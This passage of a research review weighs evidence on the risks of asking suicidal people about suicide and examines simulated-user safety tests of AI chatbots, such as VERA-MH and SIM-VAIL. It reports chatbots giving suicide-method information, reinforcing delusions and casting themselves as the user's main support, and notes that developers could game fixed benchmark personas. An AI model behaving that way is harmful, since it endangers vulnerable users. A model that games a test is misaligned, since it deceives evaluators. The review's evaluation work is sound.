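These results seem to suggest that asking about suicide is mildly protective, especially for adolescents, whose ideation fell by nearly twice as much as adults' did. But Blades and colleagues report the fall as a change from before the exposure to after it, so some of it might have happened without any questions. Polihronis and colleagues, in *What's the harm in asking?*, avoided this problem by combining only studies that compared people who were asked with people who were not. They rated 17 studies, were able to combine eight, and found no statistically significant effect in either direction on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-injury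 or distress. DeCou and Schumann (2018), in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, likewise found no significant harm across 13 articles.

The three teams drew on the same fairly small body of research, so their agreement counts for less than three independent results would. DeCou and Schumann think their findings should allay fears about assessment and support screening everybody. But Polihronis and colleagues want more good trials before drawing a firm conclusion, having rated the randomised trials as having a low or unclear risk of bias and the other studies as low to moderate in quality. Their caution seems right about the possible benefit, which may not exist. The evidence against harm, however, is strong enough that a board should not reject a study merely because it includes a questionnaire about suicide.

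### Asking several times a day

A month-long trial of an AI assistant would need more than one questionnaire. Suicidal thoughts can change within hours, so researchers increasingly track them with short phone surveys sent several times a day, a method called ecological momentary assessment (EMA). A participant might be asked the same questions about wanting to die a hundred times in three weeks, so findings about a single screening may not apply.

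In *Does assessing suicidality frequently and repeatedly cause harm?*, Law, Furr and colleagues randomly assigned 282 adults, many with borderline personality disorder, to groups that did or did not get frequent questions about suicide. They found little evidence that the questions led to suicidal thoughts or behaviour, even in participants with the disorder. A few effects reached or approached statistical significance, which can happen by chance when researchers test many outcomes.

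Most other studies of this kind have no comparison group, so researchers check whether participants get worse over time. Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Miss the Moment*, reviewed 23 of them and found no evidence that repeated questions systematically worsened mood or suicidal thinking. Typically, about three-quarters of those invited agreed to take part, and they answered 70% of the surveys.

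In their own later study, Kivelä and colleagues sent four surveys a day for three weeks to 82 adults who had attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts in the past year. Average ratings of mood and suicidal thinking stayed flat from the first survey to the last.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, followed 83 outpatients in China, mostly teenagers and young adults with depression or bipolar disorder. They surveyed participants three times a day for two or four weeks, and suicidal thoughts declined slightly over that time. The surveys may not have caused the decline, because whenever someone reported strong suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a team member contacted them within 15 minutes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this contact may have influenced the result. Their analysis also adjusted for participants'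 mood at each survey. If the questions worsened suicidal thoughts by lowering people's mood, this adjustment would hide some of the harm.

*Asking preadolescents about suicide*, published in January 2026, describes a study that sent screening questions to 192 children aged 8 to 12 for a year. Children who had already had suicidal thoughts or behaviour (the higher-risk group) received the questions weekly, and the others received them monthly. In the higher-risk group 7% of completed screens were positive, and in the lower-risk group 1.6% were. The researchers found no sign that the questions increased suicidal thoughts in either group. All the children belonged to a long-running study of depression that had recruited them at ages 3 to 6, so their families were more used to research than most.

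### How an average can hide harm

The averages were flat, but some participants said the surveys had affected them. Kivelä and colleagues asked about this at the end of the three weeks, and 58 participants answered. Thirteen said the surveys had worsened their mood, and 13 said the surveys had improved it. Ten (18%) said the surveys had triggered suicidal thoughts, and six (10%) said the surveys had made such thoughts worse.

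In a study of 100 participants who rate their suicidal thoughts from 0 to 10, ten could get worse by three points while the other 90 improve by a third of a point each. The average change would be zero, even though one participant in ten would be in considerably more danger. The improvement in the other 90 may be the ordinary recovery of people who joined at a low point, rather than an effect of the study.

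For *What do young adolescents think about taking part in longitudinal self-harm research?*, Lockwood, Townsend and colleagues (2018) gave a survey about self-harm to pupils at three English schools, most of them aged 13 or 14, and had them rate their mood before and after. Among the 594 who completed both this survey and a second one twelve weeks later, mood did not change overall the first time, but it fell in girls who had harmed themselves and rose in boys who had. The second survey lowered mood overall, with no clear difference by sex or history of self-harm. Between the two surveys, 25 pupils harmed themselves for the first time. That is worrying, but self-harm often begins at about this age, and without a comparison group that had not taken the survey, we cannot tell whether the survey played any part.

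Participants can also react to something other than the questions about suicide, since a long questionnaire about one's feelings can be depressing even if it never mentions death. Harris and Goh (2016), in *Is suicide assessment harmful to participants?*, randomly assigned 259 people to a survey with intensive questions about suicide and death or to a control survey. About 20% of participants reacted positively, 24% negatively and the rest neutrally. Participants with depression lost some of their positive mood in both conditions, so the content about suicide was probably not the main cause for them.

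In *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026) studied bad reactions to phone surveys by interviewing 16 people in Germany who had recently been psychiatric inpatients after a suicide attempt or suicidal crisis. All 16 had been in a study that sent them four surveys a day for about three weeks after discharge, then four a day on two days a week for six months. Each participant was sent about 300 surveys of around 30 questions.

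Some of the 16 participants said the surveys had no effect on their suicidal thoughts, or helped them see those thoughts in perspective. Others said the prompts made the thoughts stronger, particularly when they were already having a bad time. For a few, a prompt brought up suicide when they had not been thinking about it. These effects faded within hours. Three participants attempted suicide during the study, but nobody said the surveys had led them to plan, prepare for or carry out an attempt.

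These accounts help to explain why the statistical studies find no effect. If a prompt makes someone feel worse for two hours and the next survey arrives after four, no survey records the change. A trend line over several weeks misses it too, because the effect comes and goes with the person's state. In Kivelä and colleagues' study, even the participants who said the surveys had triggered suicidal thoughts showed no rise in their ratings over the three weeks. They may have misremembered, or blamed the surveys for thoughts that would have come anyway. Interviewing them cannot settle this, because they cannot know how they would have felt without the prompt. Even so, researchers should warn people about this effect before they join, because nearly one respondent in five reported it.

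In Kivelä and colleagues' study, participants with post-traumatic stress disorder or more traits of borderline personality disorder were more likely to say that the surveys had triggered suicidal thoughts. Those who began the study with worse depression, anxiety or suicidal ideation were more likely to say that the surveys had made such thoughts worse. These associations are tentative, because only ten people reported the first reaction and six the second. If they hold, the people at greater risk of these reactions are those an AI safety trial would most want to include.

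Researchers also cannot rely on such people to come forward. Kivelä and colleagues urged all participants to contact the team immediately if the study was affecting their mood or functioning. Nobody did, though 13 later said that their mood had worsened. All 13 went on to the next phase. They may have found the effect tolerable or thought the study worthwhile despite it.

### Who is missing from the evidence

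The people in these studies chose to take part, and most were well enough to do so. Of the 209 people who signed up for Kivelä and colleagues' study, 90 attended the first interview and 82 enrolled. The researchers excluded people with bipolar disorder, psychotic disorders or severe substance dependence. Chen and colleagues excluded anyone with psychotic symptoms, and anyone whose psychiatrist thought they needed immediate intensive treatment. So we can learn almost nothing from these two studies about people with psychosis, who might react quite differently to a stream of messages from a phone. Two of Chen and colleagues' patients, neither of them psychotic, said they felt monitored.

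Others enrol and then stop answering. In Kivelä and colleagues' study, the response rate fell from 91% on the first day to 68% on the last, and about 30% of participants never gave feedback. If the surveys triggered suicidal thoughts in none of those people, the rate for the whole sample was 12%; if they did so in all of them, it was 43%. Neither extreme is likely, but the estimate depends heavily on the participants who gave no feedback.

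Missing a survey may be a sign of danger. Some of the people Spangenberg and colleagues interviewed had stopped answering during a crisis, or thought they would. They described being dissociated (cut off from their surroundings and feelings), having tunnel vision, or having decided to die and no longer caring about the questions. The team also cites earlier work in which missed surveys predicted suicide attempts. But people also miss surveys for many ordinary reasons, such as a new job or a lost phone, and some people keep answering during a crisis. One participant who attempted suicide twice during the study had reported being highly suicidal in the surveys before the attempts. The team had told participants that it would not monitor their answers.

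Even the interviews missed many people with bad experiences, though they were meant to include them. During the months of interviewing, 76 people finished or left the study. The team reached 27 who agreed to a final follow-up, and interviewed 16. Spangenberg and colleagues presume that the people they lost were doing worse. Participants who had answered fewer surveys also talked about reactions to them more often in interviews, so the true share of bad reactions could be higher than among the people interviewed.

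Short follow-up is another limitation. Gould and colleagues followed students for two days, and the general practice trial followed patients for two weeks, but a suicide attempt may come months after whatever contributed to it. Attempts are also too rare for most of these studies to detect a change. Nugent and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials that recorded 130 suicide attempts and 19 suicides among 19,639 depressed patients. At that rate, a trial of 200 people would have about one attempt, and doubling the risk would add about one more. Trials of recently suicidal people would have more attempts, but still not many.

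Huisman and Kerkhof (2017) found that including suicidal people in research does not increase suicides or attempts, according to *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands*, a trial protocol.

A 2015 letter to a psychiatric journal argued that ethics committees should still consider that one participant might attempt suicide after being asked about it. Nugent and colleagues treat this as part of the myth. The letter is right that no study could rule out a single case. But a doctor who asks a patient about suicide takes the same risk, so a committee that refused every study on this ground would also have to object to ordinary care.

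### Stronger exposures

Some researchers have exposed participants to much stronger material than questions. *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* (Huang, Funsch and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies in which university students wearing virtual reality headsets could simulate taking their own lives in a realistic scene. Researchers use this method because they cannot ethically experiment on real suicidal behaviour, and they hope virtual behaviour will reveal some of its causes.

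The first study had 118 participants, of whom 62 had thought about or attempted suicide in the past. Each went through two scenes and could choose virtual suicide or a safe alternative. Among the 106 who came back a month later, both groups were less agitated and less self-critical than before, and clinicians' ratings of suicide risk had not worsened.

The questionnaire about suicidal thoughts and behaviour is much less informative. At the first visit, the researchers asked participants whether they had ever seriously considered suicide, and at the second, whether they had done so since the first. Of the students with a history, 61% said yes the first time and 4% the second. Because the first question covered a lifetime and the second only a month, the comparison could hardly have shown an increase. The study also had no group that skipped the suicide scenes, so the improvements may have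 happened anyway.

For the second study, Huang and colleagues followed up with students from an earlier experiment that had randomly assigned 287 people to suicide scenes or neutral ones. Over three-quarters of those given the suicide scenes had carried out at least one virtual suicide. About 21 months later, 159 of the 287 answered a survey. Four of the 79 who had seen suicide scenes reported suicidal thoughts since the experiment, compared with two of the 80 who had seen neutral ones. Nobody reported a plan or an attempt.

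This follow-up was much longer than those in the other trials, but the groups were small. Huang and colleagues say they could reliably detect only a medium effect on suicidal thoughts, which by the usual definition would be a rise from 2.5% to about 16%. They observed a doubling, which could easily be either chance or a real effect. Nearly half the original participants did not respond, and the researchers had not selected participants for being at risk.

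Huang and colleagues conclude that suicide-related material about as intense as their simulated suicide, or less so, is unlikely to do lasting harm. That may be true in other short laboratory experiments, but every session in their studies ended with a pleasant scene to lift the participant's mood, a suicide risk assessment by trained staff and a debriefing. An AI assistant that someone uses alone at night, without these safeguards, might be more dangerous even if its language is much gentler than a simulated suicide.

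### The questions and the product are separate risks

A field trial of an AI assistant exposes participants to both the researchers' questions and the assistant. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns the questions. It applies well to the parts of the trial that resemble earlier research, such as a screening interview or a phone survey with fixed wording. A board can treat these parts as unlikely to cause lasting harm to adults who have agreed to take part, while expecting a minority to feel distressed for some hours.

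Very little of this evidence applies to the assistant, because it composes replies to what the participant writes, and those replies may be harmful. If a participant writes that their family would be better off without them, an assistant might gently disagree, but it might also agree, help with a plan, or repeat a crisis number and end the conversation. Participants in the trials of screening questions could not receive a reply that encouraged suicide, because a survey moves on to its next question whatever they enter.

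The amount of contact also differs. Participants in Kivelä and colleagues' study took less than three minutes on average to complete each survey, so someone who answered all 81 would have spent under four hours on them over three weeks. Some people talk to an AI assistant for longer than that in a day. No study of survey questions has involved anything equivalent to Sophie Rottenberg's months of conversations with ChatGPT.

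Even a fixed questionnaire can feel like company. One person Spangenberg and colleagues interviewed, who had no outpatient therapist and was struggling to find one, called the survey app "an everyday companion of sorts" and found it comforting to know that its developers were out there somewhere. Others felt less lonely because of the surveys, even though the team had told them that nobody would monitor their answers. A trial of an AI assistant might produce more of this benefit, but participants could also come to depend on an assistant that answers warmly at any hour, and miss it badly when the trial ends.

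Medicine already separates the risk of asking about suicide from the risk of the treatment being tested. Researchers routinely ask patients in antidepressant trials about suicidal thoughts, and nobody takes the safety of those questions as evidence that the drug is safe. Nugent and colleagues note that a common class of antidepressants carries the FDA's strongest warning about suicide risk, although no child or adolescent died by suicide in 24 trials with 4,582 patients. They also describe four placebo-controlled trials of drugs to prevent bipolar episodes, where two suicides and eight attempts occurred, all among patients taking the active drug. These numbers are too small to prove that the drugs were responsible, but investigators had to consider the possibility, and studies of survey questions could not have helped them do so.

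School programmes offer a comparison that doesn't involve drugs. *Tips from Other Journals*, Wellbery's summary for family doctors of the trial by Gould and colleagues, points out that some school-based suicide prevention programmes have no benefit and may cause harm, whereas the screening in the trial did not cause harm. Both involve talking to teenagers about suicide, but programmes also teach them about it, and the teaching can be wrong or badly worded. An AI assistant is more like a programme than the screening, but nobody has reviewed what it will say in advance.

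A board can make two opposite mistakes if it does not keep these risks apart. It might reject a trial because the questionnaires mention suicide, despite good evidence that they are fairly safe. Or it might accept the meta-analyses as evidence that the whole trial is safe, when none of them covers the assistant. Researchers should justify the assistant separately, with results from tests that put no participant in danger. (If they recruit red-teamers who have been suicidal, they also need to consider the distress of writing dangerous prompts, which is different again from answering a survey.)

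In principle, a trial can separate the risk of the assistant from the risk of the surveys. If all participants answer the same surveys and only a randomly chosen half use the assistant, a difference between the halves is due to the assistant and not to the surveys alone. But the two could still interact. A survey late in the evening might bring on suicidal thoughts that would have faded by midnight, and the participant might take them to the assistant on the same phone. Researchers could make it easier to reach a person at that moment. Spangenberg and colleagues' app listed several emergency contacts, and one participant suggested replacing them with a single 24-hour hotline.

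## Tests with simulated users and expert judges

Before researchers give an AI assistant to suicidal participants, they can test how it answers simulated messages from suicidal users. A language model plays the person at risk, and a second model or a panel of clinicians rates the replies. Ethics review is rarely an obstacle to such tests, but it is difficult to establish whether simulated users behave like suicidal people and whether experts can recognise a safe reply.

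### VERA-MH

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is a free, public test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Its makers work for Spring Health, a mental health company. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps.

First, a language model plays the user by following one of 100 written personas. Clinicians chose to have 30 personas at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and, as a control group, 10 at no risk. Each persona also has an age, a level of isolation, a recent trigger and a level of openness about suicidal thoughts. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several neat paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues now instruct them to leave if the chatbot has nothing more to offer, and many end the conversation in apparent frustration. The recommended test is two conversations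 per persona, each up to 30 turns long.

Second, another language model judges each conversation. It checks whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept to the limits of an AI. Early judges received the whole scoring guide at once, and nobody could tell why they gave a particular rating. The current judge answers up to 35 narrow questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failures. In each of the five areas, the first failure it finds sets the rating to either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal but low potential for harm". A chatbot gets "best practice" only if the judge finds no failure.

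Third, the program reports how often the chatbot received each rating in each area. It gives no overall score, which makes chatbots harder to rank but prevents a warm tone from making up for dangerous advice. Belli and colleagues put the cost of testing one chatbot at about $220 in May 2026.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared the AI judge with clinicians, using an earlier version with only ten personas. They simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and three clinicians rated each one. To measure agreement they used Krippendorff's alpha:

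α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between their majority rating and the AI judge. Three other models did about as well in the judge's role. By the judge's ratings, the chatbot failed to confirm whether the user was suicidal or unsafe in half of the conversations, and it gave information about possible suicide methods in two conversations.

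An alpha of 0.81 is high, but depending on the model, the judge still missed 15% to 23% of the cases in which most of the clinicians saw high potential for harm. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the scoring guide, which probably raised their agreement. The authors hold shares in the company, which could benefit if other chatbots have to meet a standard that it wrote. They have published the code, conversations and ratings, so outsiders can repeat the analysis with their own clinicians.

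### SIM-VAIL

VERA-MH's simulated users describe their troubles and react to the chatbot's replies, while those in SIM-VAIL also try to make the chatbot fail. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a distorted belief confirmed or getting approval for something risky. Each of the 30 resulting simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to stay in character while drawing the chatbot towards a safety failure, without directly asking how to commit self-harm or violence. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the chatbot failed. Another Claude model then scored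 the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores were worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. They also tended to get worse as a conversation went on. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims received safer replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute this to what they call a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which usually supportive behaviour reinforces a particular illness. For example, warm agreement may comfort someone who is sad but strengthen a delusion in someone who is psychotic.

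Newer chatbots generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best. Because Claude models had also played the users and judged the replies, the team retested it with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average score worsened from 1.0 to 1.9, which was still better than the second-best chatbot's 3.0 in the original test. All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

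Simulated users also let the team replay a conversation with one message changed, which nobody could do with real people. When they replaced the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, its next five replies were somewhat safer too. When they instead rewrote the user's message just before that reply to be calmer, the chatbot's new reply was much safer. An early correction may therefore have a lasting benefit. But if one message from the user changes the result this much, the scores depend heavily on how realistically the simulated user writes.

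The paper calls the method "clinically validated", mainly because 27 doctors rated a sample of the replies. The correlation between two doctors' ratings of the same reply was only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and between a doctor's and the AI judge's it was 0.49. The judge therefore agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, which is a low standard. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. The judge agreed more closely with a psychiatrist who rated 270 whole conversations, but he had helped to design the test. One of the senior authors works for Microsoft, which paid for the doctors' ratings and makes a competing assistant, Copilot, that was not among the nine tested.

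### Current chatbots after a refusal

In September 2026 Nepal and colleagues tested 17 newer chatbots with their script, in which a suicidal user keeps declining outside help. The chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of first replies, but differed widely after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals.

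Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help but rarely asked whether the user was safe after the subject changed. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal but rarely mentioned outside help again. Neither approach looks like good care. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% asked what was stopping them.

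In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions, the newer one gave up sooner. Newer chatbots mostly did better in SIM-VAIL, but that test measures different behaviour. The Claude models would rank near the bottom on a test that counts referrals and near the top on one that counts questions about safety. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested which kind of persistence gets people to seek help, so we can't yet tell which ranking matters more.

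These three tests all reach the chatbot through the interface for programmers, whereas the consumer app may add hidden instructions, safety filters or a memory of earlier chats. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, avoided this problem by using the public versions of six products. They ran 960 simulated conversations, each 20 turns long, with personas who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Grok 4.3 recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of them contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. The figure was 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and between 77% and 93% for the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. A test that only checks whether a chatbot notices a crisis could therefore pass a dangerous product. However, experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but not how the AI judge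 applied them, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large differences between products.

### Whether simulated users resemble real ones

The most direct check comes from outside mental health. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people who worked through 165 practical tasks with an AI system to 31 models playing the user. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style and not frustrated or ambiguous enough, so the AI system succeeded more often with them than with people. If simulated patients are also too cooperative, a test will make a chatbot look safer than it is. But SIM-VAIL's simulated users are told to cause trouble, which could make a chatbot look less safe than it is. We therefore can't correct the scores by assuming they always err in one direction.

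In mental health, evaluators have mostly asked clinicians whether the simulated users seem real. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians who read a few early conversations found the users highly realistic. In the larger study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians typically rated the users 4 out of 5 for how they came across as people with mental health concerns, but 3 out of 5 for how they communicated, and noticed that the users repeated themselves. The doctors in SIM-VAIL were more convinced, and judged 80% of the user messages they saw to be plausible or genuine.

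Such ratings are weak evidence, because clinicians may not know what a realistic message to a chatbot looks like. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians are probably most familiar with therapy sessions, and that people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. A message that seems artificial to a therapist could therefore be typical of what people send to chatbots.

Another check is whether the model playing the patient follows its instructions. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), simulated patients matched their written descriptions on all 26 characteristics tested, including how severe their alcohol problem was. This check is necessary because a simulated patient meant to be severely ill is useless if the model plays a mild case, but it cannot show that the description resembles a real person.

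Better source material may make simulated users more realistic. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to delusions and distress, bases its 30 personas on 40 documented cases. *SimAI* (2026) describes simulated patients built on a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations that trigger or reinforce one another. Each turn of the conversation activates part of the network, which shapes the patient's reply. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed these simulated patients and rated them more authentic than those made with other methods.

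These methods do not replace a comparison with what suicidal people actually write. Bentley and colleagues plan to use real conversations for this, while Weilnhammer and colleagues say they did not calibrate their simulated users against real patients. The comparison also needs human readers. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) uses real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, but language models labelled the reactions, simulated the users and checked the text, with no human coding. If the models all misrepresent how people argue in the same way, this kind of check could miss the error.

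### Indirect and slowly building distress

A person considering suicide may only hint at it, for example by mentioning that they have given away their dog or asking how long a life insurance policy has to run. VERA-MH's personas are supposed to include people who disclose little, but the model playing them tends to disclose too much. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians' ratings of how openly the simulated users disclosed matched the assigned level only 36.5% of the time. With three levels, random guessing would match about a third of the time. Most mismatches were by a single level, but the study gives little assurance that the test covers people who only hint.

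Clinicians can write the hints themselves. Judd and colleagues gave clinicians seven risk factors to bring up one at a time, such as hopelessness or a past stay in a psychiatric hospital, and each clinician put them into their own words. The model they tested, OLMo-2-32b, often failed to acknowledge the risk factor explicitly. This method is slower. Their sessions lasted about 90 minutes each and produced only 829 rated replies in total. But it gives evaluators control over how much the user reveals, which they don't yet have when a model plays the user.

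Slow deterioration is harder to simulate. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) argues that the usual tests are far too short because harmful spirals often last for hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. One 16-year-old in California who died by suicide had exchanged more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Long conversations can also affect the chatbot. In a 40-turn test that OpenAI published in October 2025, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation went on, while the October version was steadier.

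Running longer simulations may reveal little more. In pilot tests by Liao and colleagues, most conversations had converged by about the fifteenth turn, possibly because the chatbots had settled into a pattern or the simulated users had run out of new things to bring up. VERA-MH also treats every conversation as the first, so it cannot detect whether a chatbot becomes more intimate or more permissive as it remembers a user over several weeks.

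Even a very long simulation leaves out what happens between conversations. Morrin notes that people can deteriorate without the chatbot writing anything obviously unsafe, for example by losing sleep, using it compulsively or withdrawing from friends. Two people can write the same words in different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. A simulated user cannot reproduce these differences, because it has no state of mind beyond its instructions and the text.

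### When experts disagree

An AI judge can only be as good as the clinical opinion it imitates. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether psychiatrists share such an opinion. At Stanford, they wrote 90 messages from invented users and collected replies to each from four language models, 360 in total. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes on the rating scales, then each rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the reply explained the limits of an AI.

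The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight criteria. The main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies rather than from the raters or from error. Researchers usually call values below 0.40 poor. The correlation was 0.269 overall, and ranged from 0.087 for the limits of an AI to 0.295 for active listening. For the limits of an AI, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have by chance.

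The psychiatrists disagreed about every topic, and somewhat more about the most dangerous ones. Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, although their figures show slightly more on hallucinations. The psychiatrists' ratings were on average 0.602 points from their mean for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.566 for self-harm. The lowest figure was 0.461, for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). For comparison, ratings of 3, 4 and 5 for the same reply would give 0.67. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably not due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

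In interviews, each psychiatrist explained a consistent approach. The first began by asking whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly generous if it could not. The second cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought that a safe but cold reply could fail by driving them away. The third emphasised cultural context and wanted the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did this, so the third psychiatrist scored 332 of the 360 replies 2 for the limits of an AI. These included 163 of the 170 replies that the first psychiatrist scored 4 on this factor, and averaging the two scores for those replies gives 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

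More experts would not necessarily help. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that more than 100 psychiatrists polled at a professional meeting split almost evenly on the safety, empathy and correctness of replies. One of the three raters said there is no objective test for a good response.

Three psychiatrists are a very small sample, and they saw single replies without the rest of a conversation. Measures of agreement also fall when a rater gives nearly everything the same score, as the third psychiatrist did. Still, agreement was much lower than in VERA-MH. Krippendorff's alpha across all factors was 0.147 for the Stanford psychiatrists and 0.77 for the Spring Health clinicians.

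Much of this difference probably comes from the questions. Raters can agree more easily on whether a chatbot gave a crisis number than on how empathetic it was from 1 to 5. But narrow questions don't resolve the experts' disagreement, because somebody has to decide beforehand which behaviours count as faults. VERA-MH marks a chatbot down if it doesn't remind the user that it is an AI, which is close to the third psychiatrist's view and would seem too strict to the first. Even with narrow questions, the Spring Health clinicians' most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", because a different answer to one question can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

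A team preparing a field trial should keep the ratings separate. If two psychiatrists find a reply acceptable and a third thinks it could lead to a death, the average is reassuring when it shouldn't be. The team should read that reply and decide whether the third psychiatrist has a point. They should also ask people who have been suicidal, because clinicians' agreement on a reply cannot show how someone in crisis would take it.

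### From scores to real users

A VERA-MH score depends on three assumptions: that the AI judge agrees with clinicians, that the clinicians can recognise a harmful reply, and that the replies they call harmful do harm people. Bentley and colleagues have good evidence for the first. The Stanford study casts doubt on the second. There is almost no evidence for the third, and Bentley and colleagues say they do not know whether their results carry over to real conversations or to what happens to users. *Lost in Delusion* includes a similar warning that only a study following real people under clinical supervision could show whether a pattern of replies makes psychosis worse.

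Evaluators have begun to compare tests with real use. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health support chatbot, meant to check risk estimates from test sets. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports that a language model flagged 800 of the conversations as high risk for suicide or self-harm. Ash's own detector had caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and judged 80 to be high risk. Ash may still have replied appropriately in those 80, because the model behind it also handles risk itself. An audit like this shows whether a detector works on real messages, but not whether the people who wrote them were better or worse off afterwards.

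A company can also improve its score without making its chatbot safer. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, but its 100 personas are fixed and public, so a developer could train a chatbot to handle those personas specifically. Belli and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a company could run the test several times and publish the best result. Independent evaluators can reduce both problems by running the test themselves and keeping some personas secret.

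### What simulation can settle before anyone is recruited

Despite these faults, it would be wrong to skip simulation and start with people. Evaluators can have a simulated user announce a plan to die tonight a thousand times, to many chatbots and versions, and a harmful reply hurts nobody. In a month-long trial with 200 participants, such a message might arrive only a few times, and each time the researchers would have to step in rather than wait to see how the assistant responded. Simulation also lets evaluators check a developer's fix the same day.

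Failures in these tests are more informative than successes. If an assistant explains a suicide method to a plausible simulated user, researchers should not give it to suicidal participants until the developer has fixed the fault, even if they do not know how realistic the simulation is on average. If an assistant gives no dangerous replies in 200 independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% per conversation. Twenty runs of VERA-MH would cost about $4,400 and, if none of the 4,000 conversations contained a dangerous reply, would lower that limit to less than 0.1%. But the limit applies only to people who write like the personas, and repeated conversations with the same 100 personas are not fully independent.

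Simulation can show whether an assistant has glaring faults, whether a new version is worse than the old one on a defined behaviour, and which situations bring out its worst replies. Researchers can also test the trial's safeguards by sending simulated disclosures through the whole system, at three in the morning as well as at noon, and timing how long a clinician takes to phone. They should use the same app and settings as participants will, since results from the programming interface (API) may not apply to the app.

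Researchers cannot use tests with simulated users and expert judges to determine how often real participants will receive a harmful reply, whether they will come to depend on the assistant, or whether repeating a referral ten times saves more people than it drives away. The results also go out of date quickly. Nepal and colleagues found significant changes between consecutive versions of the same chatbot, so a team that tests an assistant in March and enrols participants in May may be giving them a different version from the one it tested. The team should ask the company to keep the version fixed throughout the trial, or rerun the tests before participants get an update.

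## Learning from conversations that have already happened

People at risk have been confiding in AI assistants for years, so evaluators can study real experiences without arranging new conversations. They can ask users what happened, read users' public posts, collect conversations that users donate, or rely on what AI companies publish about their own logs. Each source misses some people, particularly those who have died.

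### Surveys and interviews

Consent is simplest in a survey because participants can learn what the study is about before they agree or refuse. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to an AI assistant in a mental health crisis. The researchers chose writing over interviews because earlier work suggests that writing about a traumatic event carries less risk than retelling it aloud. Writing also allows anonymity, and a survey is easier to abandon than an interview. The researchers gave links to mental health resources throughout. For more depth, they interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates instead of going back to the respondents.

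Of the 53 respondents, 42 were satisfied with the conversation they described, and over half had never tried a helpline. We can't generalise from either figure. The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of a mental health charity, and someone who had tried AI once and given up would be unlikely to spend 45 minutes describing it. They also did not ask for transcripts, so they learned only what respondents remembered of the assistant's replies.

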